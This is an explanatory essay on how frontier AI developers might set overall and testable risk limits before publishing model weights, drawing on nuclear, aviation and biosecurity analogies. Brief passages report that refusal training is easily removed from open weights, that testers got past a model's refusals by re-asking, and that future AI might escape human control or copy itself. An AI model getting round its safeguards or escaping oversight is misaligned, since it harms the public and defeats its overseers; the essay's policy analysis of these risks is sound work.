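# Global and operational risk tolerance in decisions to release frontier model weights

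## What risk tolerance means when model weights are released

An AI model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to any input. Anyone with a copy and enough computing hardware can run the model. A company that finishes training a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable general-purpose models of its day) must therefore decide who may use it and who, if anyone, gets the weights. The company's risk tolerance is the amount of risk of severe harm, such as a biological attack or the crippling of a power grid, that it accepts in making that decision. Its global risk tolerance is a limit on the total risk from all its models. Its operational risk tolerance is a set of measurable thresholds, many of them test scores, that staff use in place of that limit when judging a particular model.

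The company has four broad options. It can keep the model for internal use, host it on its own servers so that customers can use it without receiving the weights, or give access only to vetted users. It can also publish the weights, which lets anyone download, run and modify the model. Such a model is called open-weight. There are finer steps between these options. The Institute for Security and Technology's *How Does Access Impact Risk* (2023) treats download for approved applicants, download for anyone and full openness as separate levels, all more open than access through a programming interface. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes tiers, based on risk assessment and demonstrated safety. Widening access step by step, with publication of the weights last if at all, is called staged release.

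Publishing a model's weights is the only release option that a developer cannot undo. In April 2026, Anthropic instead gave vetted users access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without human help. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic's own researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that trusted defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anthropic could have ended this access if the arrangement had gone badly.

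### What a developer gives up on publication

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the important boundary at the point where anyone can download the weights. Until then, the developer can update its safety filters, monitor how people use the model, cut off an account or shut the whole system down, but it can do none of these things to copies that other people have downloaded.

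Several safeguards work only while the developer hosts the model. Every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can detect an account that keeps asking about pathogen cultivation, but it can't see requests to a private copy. Filters are usually separate programs that screen requests and answers, so someone with the weights can run the model without them. When somebody discovers a way around a hosted model's safeguards, the developer can fix the weakness for all users at once, whereas releasing a corrected version of an open-weight model doesn't change the old copies. The developer also can't recall the weights, since anyone who has downloaded them can pass them on.

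Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and this is one kind of safeguard that stays with the weights when they are released. But the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, regards this training as often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, also reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task. The testers didn't need to reverse the training, because they got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

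Safeguards on hosted models can fail too. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) pointed out that users can bypass a closed model's safeguards with clever prompts, or remove them through fine-tuning where the developer offers that service. Developers therefore have imperfect control over hosted models and very little over models whose weights they have released. The difference is greatest after something goes wrong, when the host of a model can still act.

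Much of what people value in open weights comes from the same loss of control. As AISI notes, users can run such models without sending data back to the provider, adapt them to special tasks, and build on them without the risk that a company will alter or withdraw them. Some safety research also needs the weights. A developer that releases weights openly cannot give a hospital or laboratory the permanent access it wants without giving attackers the same access.

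### Risk over a period, before and after safeguards

In a release decision, risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) define it this way in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, and consider benefits only when choosing how much risk is acceptable. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) add a period of time. They prefer to express a tolerance as probability times severity per unit of time, for example a ceiling on the yearly chance of a given sum in economic damage. Where severity can't be sensibly quantified, they accept a described scenario with a numerical probability, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

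The period a risk tolerance covers is easy to leave out, but it greatly affects the total risk. If a model carries a constant 1% chance per year of contributing to a disaster, the chance over ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or a little under 10%. The host of a model can stop this risk from accumulating by retiring the model. With published weights, the risk continues for as long as people keep copies and find them useful. The yearly chance may also rise as users build better tools around the model, or fall as defenders close the holes it could exploit.

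A second distinction is between inherent risk, which is the risk a model poses before safeguards are taken into account, and residual risk, which is what remains afterward. Residual risk is the one to compare with a tolerance. European law already uses the idea for some systems. Koessler and colleagues quote the clause of the EU's AI Act that requires the residual risk of a "high-risk" AI system to be "judged to be acceptable". The gap between inherent and residual risk may be wide for a hosted model, but it is smaller for an open-weight model because the developer can count only safeguards that withstand deliberate attempts to remove them.

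### Thresholds on compute, capability and risk

A threshold is a value, set in advance, above which a developer or regulator considers further safety measures necessary. Thresholds can be set on several different quantities, and treating these as interchangeable causes much confusion in this area. Koessler and colleagues, who found only tangential earlier scholarship on AI risk thresholds, distinguish three kinds of threshold by what each measures and its purpose.

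A compute threshold refers to the amount of calculation used to train a model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Developers can easily measure training compute and forecast it before training starts, but it is a poor guide to danger. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look.

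A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen. Capability is a better indicator of danger than compute, and evaluators can test for it. Crossing the threshold triggers safeguards or, under some policies, rules out release.

A risk threshold states directly how much risk is too much. In an example from Koessler and colleagues, a system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of economic damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. Risk thresholds are the most principled of the measures because they concern the harm itself, but they are also the hardest to apply because estimates of AI risk remain highly unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds and use them to inform, but not dictate, their capability thresholds. Companies would then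 rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

### The overall limit and the working thresholds

That division of labour resembles the relation between a global and an operational tolerance, which road safety can illustrate. Suppose a transport ministry decides that accidents should kill no more than a certain number of people a year. That maximum corresponds to the global tolerance, since it expresses how many deaths the country will accept. Drivers can't follow it and police can't enforce it, because nobody can measure how much a passing car adds to the annual death toll. So the ministry also sets speed limits, which correspond to the operational tolerance. Speed can be measured on the spot, and accident research links it to deaths well enough for the ministry to work out which limits should keep the toll under the maximum.

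Without speed limits, the ministry would learn that it had exceeded its limit on deaths only after the deaths had happened. A developer with an overall limit on risk but no thresholds has the same problem, and it is worse if the developer publishes weights, because it cannot then withdraw the model. The developer could try to estimate each model's risk directly and compare the estimate with the limit. But outsiders would have no agreed test to repeat, and Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates.

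Without the yearly figure, there is no justification for setting the speed limit at 50 rather than 70. A speed limit alone also doesn't account for the amount of traffic, so deaths can rise when traffic doubles even if every driver complies. Thresholds for single models have the same problem, because each of a developer's models may pass its tests while the total risk from all of them grows.

SaferAI, which rates AI companies on their risk management, illustrated the missing justification in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* with a type of conversation its staff kept having. One person says a developer's safeguards are too weak for the capabilities in question, because a certain kind of attack could kill more than a million people and seems quite likely. The other puts the odds at about 5% and, when asked, calls that acceptable because the risk of inaction is at least as high. Their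 apparent disagreement about a capability threshold is partly about the odds and partly about how much risk to accept, and tests can help only with the odds. The post concludes that when a company publishes thresholds without stating the risk limit behind them, the thresholds "feel arbitrary" and critics have nothing to push back against.

SaferAI also concludes that a company implicitly picks a risk tolerance whenever it sets a capability threshold, whether or not it realises this. This seems right, because some risk remains below any threshold, and a company that releases a model accepts that risk. A written limit may still rest on unreliable estimates of the risk, but writing it down lets other people see the company's judgement and dispute it.

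The terms "global" and "operational" are less settled than the idea behind them, and they do not seem to come from a single source. Other industries use names such as "risk limit", "tolerability limit" and, for risks to the business itself, "risk appetite" for the overall limit. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, which introduced SaferAI's ratings, uses the term "general risk tolerance" and says that a company must then operationalize its tolerance as capability thresholds and objectives for safeguards. Companies fell furthest short on the general risk tolerance criterion. Campos and colleagues, most of them also at SaferAI, call the limit "risk tolerance" and translate it into key risk indicators (measurable signals of danger) and key control indicators (measurable signals of protection).

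A developer's global tolerance covers all of that developer's models and no one else's; "global" here means "overall", not "worldwide". A society-wide tolerance is the most risk that a society will accept from all developers together. Campos and colleagues use "risk tolerance" in this second sense, defining it as the aggregate level of risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. They think regulators should set it through a democratic process, and they ask developers to state their own limits until a regulator does so. If ten developers each stay within a limit that would be tolerable for one, the public bears their combined risk, which can far exceed the society-wide tolerance.

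### How close open-weight models are to the frontier

When open-weight models were far weaker than the best closed ones, a developer could publish weights without giving much thought to its risk limit. That has become harder to defend, particularly in cybersecurity. AISI compared open and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated corporate networks, where a model has to carry out an attack over many steps. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks and one released just under seven months earlier on the networks. In AISI's tests of models released during most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

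AISI cautioned that open-weight developers might not repeat the jump in ability that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, largely did. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by October the research group Epoch AI had scored GLM-5.3 at 160 on its index of cyber ability, compared with 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview, but they warned that some scores rest on only a few tests. Fasano and colleagues judged GLM-5.3 strong at building complete attacks. They work for a competitor of Z.ai, but their judgment is consistent with Epoch's scores.

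*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) gives Epoch's estimate of the cyber gap, which looks larger than AISI's. Part of the difference may come from how each measures the gap. AISI measures from one release date to another, while Epoch measures back from the present, so under Epoch's method a model's lag grows by a day every day. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) shows this effect on an index of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, was 64 days behind the best public closed models when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December. All these figures leave out models that companies have built but not released, so the true gap to the frontier is probably larger.

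The gap gives defenders with access to the strongest closed models time to repair systems before similar abilities circulate without the same safeguards. It lasted about five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and Anthropic's assessment of GLM-5.3. Some people in AI safety expect governments to ban open-weight models before long. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that an American ban would be a mistake, because most of the capable open-weight models are already Chinese and would keep spreading. He wants the United States to build safer ones, and he proposes objective safety criteria that a model would have to meet before its developer received public money. Writing those criteria would first require deciding how much risk a published model may carry.

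## Setting the overall limit on risk

A developer has to decide what a risk limit will measure before choosing a number. The limit can cap the yearly chance of a stated amount of harm or, where severity is hard to quantify, the yearly chance of a described event. Campos and colleagues treat event-based limits as a stopgap and want limits to become fully quantitative in the long term.

The quantitative form of the limit is called "probability times severity", but a limit on that product can lead to different decisions from a limit stated as a pair of numbers, one for probability and one for severity. A 1% chance per year of losing $500 million and a 50% chance per year of losing $10 million both have an expected loss of $5 million a year, so a limit on the product treats them alike. A limit on the chance of losing $500 million or more restricts only the rarer, larger loss. Koessler and colleagues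 found that regulators who limit deaths usually state several pairs, each giving a number of deaths and a permitted frequency. Regulators can plot these pairs on a chart and require very large accidents to be far rarer than small ones.

The probability of a described scenario is usually easier to estimate, because the estimate doesn't have to include how many people the attack would kill. But it is harder to decide what probability would be acceptable. Their example of damage to critical infrastructure covers both an hour-long substation failure and a national blackout in winter, and the 10% yearly chance they attach to it might be strict for the first and reckless for the second. A developer that chooses this form should at least say how severe the event must be to count.

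The running example in the next few sections uses the quantitative form. An imaginary developer accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that its models contribute to an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The numbers are invented and are not a recommendation.

In this limit, "its models" includes copies of published weights that other people run. A model "contributes" to an event if the event would not have happened without it, which is the but-for test that Koessler and colleagues take from law. The event may happen anywhere, because people download the weights worldwide. American nuclear rules, by contrast, consider the population within 50 miles of a plant. Koessler and colleagues also point out that a 12-month window can miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. The imaginary developer therefore counts an event in the year it happens, however long ago the model came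 out.

Because the limit covers events that kill 1,000 people or more, the number of expected deaths it permits depends on how deadly those events are. If every such event killed exactly 1,000 people, the limit would permit one expected death a year (1,000 deaths multiplied by a probability of 1 in 1,000). If the typical event were a pandemic that killed 30 million, the same limit would permit 30,000 expected deaths a year. A developer could address this by adding a much lower limit for much larger events. The example keeps a single limit for simplicity, so it treats an event that kills 30 million people the same as one that kills 1,000.

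### Borrowing a limit from another industry

Most regulators seem to have based their limits on those already used in other industries or countries. Koessler and colleagues found that many regulators set the same limit on the risk to one individual, a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of death per year. An AI developer could also borrow a limit, and nuclear power is an obvious industry to borrow from.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) treats a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000 a year. Both figures appear in its draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), which it published for consultation in July. Koessler and colleagues give the same figures "per plant-year", but ONR's unit is one person's risk of death in a year. To estimate the risk from a particular site, ONR usually considers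 a hypothetical person with high exposure, such as someone who lives on the site boundary.

The tolerable band lies between the two levels. An operator in this band must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Critics find this test vague and say that it encourages too much caution. It is still useful to an AI developer because it calls for cheap precautions even when the risk is already below the upper limit. For example, a developer might estimate that a model's risk is below the unacceptable level but still have no good reason to leave instructions on growing pathogens in the training data.

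ONR also expects good engineering practice to bring a new facility's risk down to the lower level, but it sometimes lets an ageing plant continue at a higher risk if no practicable improvement is available in the short term and the operator has a plan to reduce the risk later. A model whose weights are still private resembles a new plant because its developer can still change it. After publication, the model is not comparable to an ageing plant, because the developer can no longer carry out a plan to reduce the risk from copies that others hold.

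In the British system, the lower level of 1 in 1,000,000 marks the point where inspectors should stop asking for improvements, according to ONR (2026). It is not a target for operators, and ONR's consultation draft renames it the "regulatory focus level" to make this clear. A developer that adopted the figure as its goal would misread the system.

For an AI developer, limits on large accidents are more relevant than limits on the risk to one person. ONR sets two risk levels for accidents at a site that kill 100 or more people, and Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for events that kill 1,000.

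| What the limit covers | Unacceptable above (per year) | Lower level (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Death of one member of the public, UK nuclear | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 100 or more deaths from accidents at one UK nuclear site | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 deaths, UK transport of dangerous substances | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 deaths, Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion |
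| 1,000 or more deaths, the imaginary AI developer | 1 in 1,000 | none set |

The imaginary developer's limit is ten times looser than the level at which British transport risk becomes unacceptable, and 1,000 times looser than the most lenient level the survey lists as acceptable. The limit isn't necessarily wrong, because a nuclear limit applies to one site and a country may have many, while the developer's limit covers everything it releases. But the developer should be able to explain the difference. Campos and colleagues say that any company that departs far from other industries' norms should justify this in writing, for instance with a detailed cost-benefit analysis.

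The main weakness of borrowing a limit from another industry is that a developer that wants a lenient limit can find a respectable industry that uses one. The table shows that the acceptable levels in the survey differ by a factor of 100,000 for the same 1,000 deaths.

Limits on individual risk give strange results when applied to a widely available AI model. The British limits work because few people live near a nuclear plant, whereas such a model might expose all 8.2 billion people on Earth to some risk. If each of them faced a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of death per year, which the British limits treat as broadly acceptable, the expected toll would be 8,200 deaths a year. No government would call that acceptable from one company's product. At the level the limits treat as unacceptable, 1 in 10,000 per year, the expected toll would be 820,000 deaths a year.

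In aviation, the limit is a rate per flight hour, so the total number of failures allowed grows with use. According to Campos and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing happen less than once per billion flight hours. A fleet that flew 10 million hours a year at this limit would average one such failure per century, and a fleet ten times as large would average one per decade. A company that hosts a model could set a similar limit per million requests. With published weights, nobody knows how many hours the copies run or what people do with them, so the developer cannot convert a rate per use into a yearly total.

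Aviation and nuclear limits also come from industries that mostly worry about accidents. Levy and Perl (2026) observe in *Bounding the Black Box* that aviation's approach to fault tolerance models failures as natural, random events, not as the work of an enemy. A terrorist with a downloaded model can keep looking for a request that works. The number of deaths a society will tolerate may still carry over from these industries, but their methods for estimating risk carry over much less well.

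### Greenblatt's estimate for biological weapons

None of the borrowed limits accounts for AI's benefits to people. Koessler and colleagues suspect that these benefits may have no equal in other industries, in which case a systematic cost-benefit analysis may be unavoidable. They found few regulators that had done one. The main exception is shipping, where regulators used company revenue to measure aviation's benefit for each death it risks, then applied that ratio to ships. Revenue is a poor measure of AI's value because it misses benefits such as scientific advances. It is even worse for open-weight models, which people can download without paying the developer.

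In an internet forum post, *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) roughly estimated the harm from openly releasing models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. He estimated that open release would kill around 100,000 more people per year in expectation than offering the models only in hosted form with good safeguards. Most of these expected deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19.

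He then valued each life at between $1 million and $10 million, a range meant to include the wider economic damage of a pandemic. For 100,000 deaths, this gives a yearly cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion. To offset it, publishing the weights would have to raise gross domestic product (GDP) by about 0.1% to 1%. Only gains from the weights being public count, since people would have the hosted model either way. Greenblatt doubted that the ordinary benefits were so large and concluded that, on these grounds alone, releasing such a model would do more harm than good.

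His estimate of 100,000 expected deaths doesn't quite follow from his figures. He put the death toll of COVID-19 at around 30 million and thought open release would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1% gives 30,000 expected deaths. Reaching 100,000 would take either an increase of about 0.33% or pandemics deadlier than COVID-19, which he considers possible. With 30,000 deaths, the damage falls to between $30 billion and $300 billion, and the required gain in GDP falls to between 0.03% and 0.3%.

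Greenblatt's range for the damage is also narrower than his real uncertainty. The tenfold spread comes entirely from the value of a life, while the number of deaths is fixed at 100,000, even though it is the less certain of the two. It depends heavily on how many people with at least some competence would try to cause a pandemic, and on whether a few well-publicised attacks would inspire more. Greenblatt understood his figure to be close to what experts in the field believed, but the formal estimates he knew of were not public. One reader compared it with the historical record. Epidemics and pandemics killed on average 0.0287% of the world's population per year between 1900 and 2023, or about 2.4 million people a year at today's population. An extra 100,000 deaths would be a rise of roughly 4%. The reader did not know whether this was too high or too low, and the comparison can't show which,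 because past pandemics are weak evidence of what terrorists would do with a new tool.

Greenblatt may have overestimated how safe the world would be without open release. If people can talk hosted models out of their safeguards, or if a similar open-weight model is already available, publishing another adds fewer deaths. He guessed that removing virology data before training might cut the risk to a half or a third, even though a determined attacker could train the model on that data afterwards. He also thought thorough screening of synthetic DNA orders could remove most of the risk at this level of ability. A developer can remove the data on its own, but screening depends on governments and DNA suppliers, so the developer shouldn't count that benefit until the screening exists.

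Greenblatt nevertheless thought, with some reluctance, that such releases were good on balance. His main worry is that AI systems far more capable than today's will escape human control, and he thinks open weights reduce that danger by helping outside researchers and making the public more aware of what AI can do. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and the expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity. By those estimates, a year of open release would offset its 100,000 deaths if it lowered the 20% by little more than a thousandth of a percentage point.

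Nobody could measure an effect that small, and it might well go the other way. Greenblatt partly acknowledges this when he says that open weights could also speed up the development of more powerful AI. When the stakes on one side are this large, almost any guess about the direction of a tiny effect determines the result of the calculation. This is a serious problem for using such a calculation to set a limit, because a developer that expects its work to save humanity could justify nearly any number of deaths.

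Despite this result, he declined to campaign for such releases, calling the deaths "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He also advised people worried about AI takeover not to campaign against the releases. He expected open release to become harmful once models could substantially speed up AI research or could copy themselves and survive without human help.

The imaginary developer's limit would rule out the release he describes. An increase of somewhat more than 0.1% in the yearly chance of a pandemic is above 1 in 1,000, so this model would exceed the limit through biological risk alone. The excess would be only slight, even though the expected deaths run to tens of thousands, because the limit counts a pandemic that kills 30 million people the same as an attack that kills 1,000.

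### What the benefits of open release can justify

Greenblatt's calculation gives little weight to the benefits of openness apart from their effect on AI takeover. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) covers them more fully. It comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. The framework describes how people outside the company can check its claims about a model and search for hidden flaws. Defenders responding to a cyberattack can adapt a model and run it on their own machines, which makes them less dependent on a few providers. Smaller firms can compete, and poorly funded researchers can build on existing work, without paying for a training run. People can adapt a model to languages that large companies neglect. More countries and organisations also gain a say in how AI develops.

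Z.ai has a commercial interest in a favourable view of open weights. But in the framework it co-wrote, Tse and colleagues say that deciding whether to release any particular frontier model requires weighing the benefits of open weights against the added risk.

A developer weighing the benefits of release should count only those that depend on publishing these weights now. A clinic that wants summaries of medical papers may do just as well with a hosted model. A clinic whose patient records must stay in the building needs weights it can run on site, but a less capable open-weight model might be enough. If a weaker model, or the same model released a year later, would provide most of the benefit, that benefit can justify only a little extra risk from publishing the strongest model now.

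Ben Brooks, a former head of public policy at the AI company Stability AI, argues in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) that keeping open models permanently behind the frontier would leave everyone who needs the best AI renting it from a handful of firms, unable to inspect or control it. By then, developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama, which gives some idea of the experimentation that open weights allow. Brooks wants powerful open models to be legal by default. He thinks governments should restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce, and only on evidence that meets a minimum standard of confidence. He would accept requiring developers to have outsiders test frontier models before release and to document the release decision.

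Brooks is right that the developer is only one of several parties who can prevent harm. Banks block suspicious payments, security firms repair software, and DNA suppliers can check their orders. A risk estimate that ignores them will be too high. But he also wrote in August 2025 that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, and since Mythos Preview that claim no longer holds for cybersecurity.

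Brooks's demand for confident evidence is harder to judge. Waiting for evidence before restricting a technology is sensible when the technology is familiar and causes frequent small accidents, since the evidence arrives before much damage is done. A catastrophe that has never happened leaves no such record. Wrongly publishing weights is also harder to correct than wrongly withholding them. A developer can release withheld weights when better evidence arrives, though the world loses the benefits of the intervening months, but it cannot take back published ones. This favours caution when the possible harm is very large and new evidence is likely to come soon. It gives much less support to withholding models indefinitely, and Brooks's warning about dependence on a few firms becomes more serious the longer the wait lasts.

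### Asking experts and the public

A developer could also ask other people how much risk is acceptable. Experts are useful for estimating probabilities. A virologist, for example, may have a well-founded view on how much a model would help an amateur grow a pathogen, but she has no special authority on whether the public should bear a 1 in 1,000 risk in return for better software. A panel that answers both kinds of question together may present its members' values as technical findings.

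Regulators have sometimes inferred the public's view of acceptable risk from behaviour. Britain's Health and Safety Executive looked at the risks people accept in common activities such as driving. This method avoids asking people about tiny probabilities, which most of us find hard to think about. But drivers choose to drive and benefit from it, while someone who has never used an AI model may face the same added risk of a pandemic as someone who uses it often.

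Asking people directly respects that difference, and Britain's nuclear risk levels came partly from such a process. Sir Frank Layfield's 1986 report on the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station recommended that the Health and Safety Executive publish guidelines on tolerable risk, which it did in HSE (1988) and revised in 1992. ONR's 2026 consultation also invited comments from residents, trade unions and campaign groups as well as the industry. But open consultations tend to attract people who already have a stake in the answer, and a company that runs its own can choose the questions and ignore the replies.

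Greenblatt suggested a citizens' assembly, in which a representative group of people studies a question before deciding it. He thought it would be a "unilateral and aggressive action" for a company to publish a model with a reasonable chance of exceeding his biological threshold, unless an impartial and legitimate third party, such as an informed assembly, had made the decision. An assembly would be better suited to setting a limit than to judging individual releases, because it could spend months on a limit that then applied for years, whereas developers now publish new models every few months. It would still represent only the population its members were drawn from.

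### Who may set the limit

The possible victims of a biological attack, unlike the developer's customers, cannot protect themselves by declining a product they consider too dangerous, and most of them will never have dealt with the company. The developer also gains revenue, reputation or influence from a looser limit. For these reasons Campos and colleagues, like Koessler and colleagues, think regulators should decide how much risk is acceptable.

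Levy and Perl have turned this view into a procedure. First, a competent authority sets an acceptable probability of failure and defines the range of conditions in which the system must meet it. Then statistical tests give an upper bound on the system's actual failure rate. Levy and Perl insist on this order because a test result can't show that a system is safe enough until somebody has defined "safe enough". If the developer chooses the figure after seeing the results, it is in effect deciding whether its own system passes.

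Their demonstration used an automatic braking system for cars. Only the first stage transfers easily to open-weight models, because the tests assume that the authority can define the conditions of use in advance and that attackers do not cause the failures. But anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it and use it in ways nobody foresaw. An outside authority could still set the limit for such a model, but it would need other ways to check whether the developer had met it.

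Leaving the choice to a public authority doesn't end the argument. Britain has had published limits on nuclear risk for nearly forty years and is still debating who should set them and whether they are too strict. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), a government-commissioned review, described an overly conservative culture and recommended that the government, rather than individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk. Shanks (2026), in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025: Government Response*, accepted on the government's behalf that the system was fragmented, slow and overly cautious. An expert panel has been working on the question, and ONR plans to revise its risk framework once it has the panel's findings. An outside authority may well choose a looser limit than the existing one, but its claim to decide rests on being answerable to the people at risk.

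No existing authority is answerable to everyone affected by the release of open weights. A national regulator can speak for its own citizens, but a pandemic that began with a downloaded model would spread to other countries. People abroad would also receive many of the benefits, including some who could not afford a hosted model. An international limit would fit the problem better, but a developer that must decide on a release this year can't wait for one.

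In the meantime, a company can consult the public and follow any guidance from regulators, as Campos and colleagues recommend. This gives its limit some credibility, though not the authority of a democratic decision. Publishing the limit well before the company has a particular model to release adds credibility, because the company has less reason to loosen it then. But no company's limit can cap the combined risk from all companies, which is another reason why somebody else must eventually set the overall limit.

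### Whether the probabilities are too uncertain to use

All of this assumes that a developer can estimate its risk well enough to compare it with a limit. Koessler and colleagues consider the difficulty of making such estimates the main argument against risk thresholds. There are few past incidents to learn from, so estimates must rely on risk models and expert judgement. Nobody has a good understanding of why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about who might attack. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) likewise found no stable scientific consensus in the field, partly because the technology changes so quickly.

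A developer would be very slow to discover from experience that its risk estimate was wrong. If the imaginary developer's risk is exactly at its limit of 1 in 1,000 per year, it has a 99% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe. If its true risk is ten times higher, it still has a 90% chance, so a decade without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that it had kept to its limit.

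The usual reply is that refusing to estimate the risk doesn't remove it. Leaving probability out can also make a policy stricter than it needs to be, which gives supporters of open weights their own reason to want numerical estimates. Koessler and colleagues noticed that companies tended to ask whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, but not how likely this was. A rule based on possibility alone might hold back a useful model because of an attack that almost nobody is able or willing to carry out.

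This reply explains why a developer should estimate the risk, but it doesn't show that the estimate will be accurate. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing a biological attack into stages, such as forming the idea, obtaining the pathogen, growing it and releasing it, and giving each stage to different assessors. An assessor who sees only one stage finds it harder to bias the total towards a convenient answer. The division helps less with honest mistakes, since errors can multiply. If the assessors of five stages each overestimate by a factor of two, the final figure is 32 times too high. Developers can also collect data on near misses and small-scale harm, which are more common than catastrophes and may show which stages the assessors have misjudged.

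When the hazard is high or knowledge of the risk is uncertain, ONR allows nuclear inspectors to concentrate on how bad an accident could be and rely less on its calculated probability. An AI developer could likewise demand much stronger evidence of safety for a model that might help someone start a pandemic than for one whose worst plausible misuse is a wave of fraud.

A developer needs a more precise risk estimate when the model is closer to the limit. Suppose that assessors put a model's yearly risk between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10,000, and the limit is 1 in 1,000. They disagree by a factor of 100, but even their highest figure is well below the limit, so the developer can act on the estimate unless it suspects that all the assessors have made the same mistake. If their range runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the limit falls in the middle, and the developer can't tell from the estimate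 whether the model exceeds it. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a risk threshold could oblige a company to run further tests with outside evaluators, or to notify its board or a regulator, who might have the power to veto the release.

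## Turning the overall limit into thresholds that can be tested

Campos and colleagues describe how a developer can turn its overall limit into testable thresholds. The developer divides the limit into shares, as it would a budget. For each share, it works out step by step how its AI could lead to harm, and from that derives the test scores at which particular safeguards become necessary.

### Dividing the risk budget

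Campos and colleagues divide the budget among capabilities and link each capability to scenarios of harm. A developer that wants its model to excel at coding might reserve a large share for the risk of cyberattacks, since coding skill makes them more likely. Experts would guide the division, considering each capability's benefits and the company's priorities.

The imaginary developer divides its overall limit by kind of harm, because one capability can contribute to several kinds. The limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The developer allots 4 in 10,000 to biological attacks, which leaves 6 in 10,000 for everything else. These numbers, like all those in the example, are invented. If every kind of harm stays within its share, the total stays within the limit, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the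 sum of their separate chances, even if the events are related.

All the shares must use the same unit. A cyberattack that destroys $5 billion of data but kills nobody uses none of the imaginary developer's budget, so a developer that also wants to limit financial damage needs a separate limit in money. When dividing the budget, a company can find reasons to give the largest share to whichever capability sells best, so it should publish those reasons along with the shares.

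### Pairing test scores with safeguards

The developer next sets thresholds in pairs, one for a key risk indicator (KRI), usually a test score, and one for a key control indicator (KCI), which measures how well safeguards work. If the KRI reaches its threshold, the KCI must reach its threshold too. Campos and colleagues say that a developer that can't meet the required KCI should pause development until it can.

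They illustrate the rule with a fictional example based on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. If a model solves 60% of the exercises, the developer must maintain "security level 3" to keep the yearly chance of more than $500 million in economic damage below 1%. (They wrote "below" $500 million, which must be a slip.) The security level measures how hard a model's weights are to steal. A developer that publishes the weights can't meet this KCI, because anyone can download them.

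Choosing any two of the limit, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold determines the third. A developer could therefore permit a more capable model by strengthening its safeguards. But Campos and colleagues observe that few safeguards exist against the most serious risks, so in practice developers mostly have to accept the existing safeguards and restrict capability instead.

Other KCIs measure how easily users can get around a model's safeguards, either on a standard test or by counting successful attempts on the host's servers each month. A developer that measures the combined effect of all its safeguards as one number can decide how much protection it needs before choosing how to provide it. KRIs can also track changes in the outside world, such as criminals' growing use of language models or improvements in the tools people build around them. A developer can't settle these KRIs with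 one round of testing before release.

### What a risk model contains

The connection between a test score and the limit comes from a risk model, which describes the steps from an AI's abilities to actual harm and puts a number on each. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine of these, covering attackers from amateur fraudsters to state spies. Each one multiplies four quantities:

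expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

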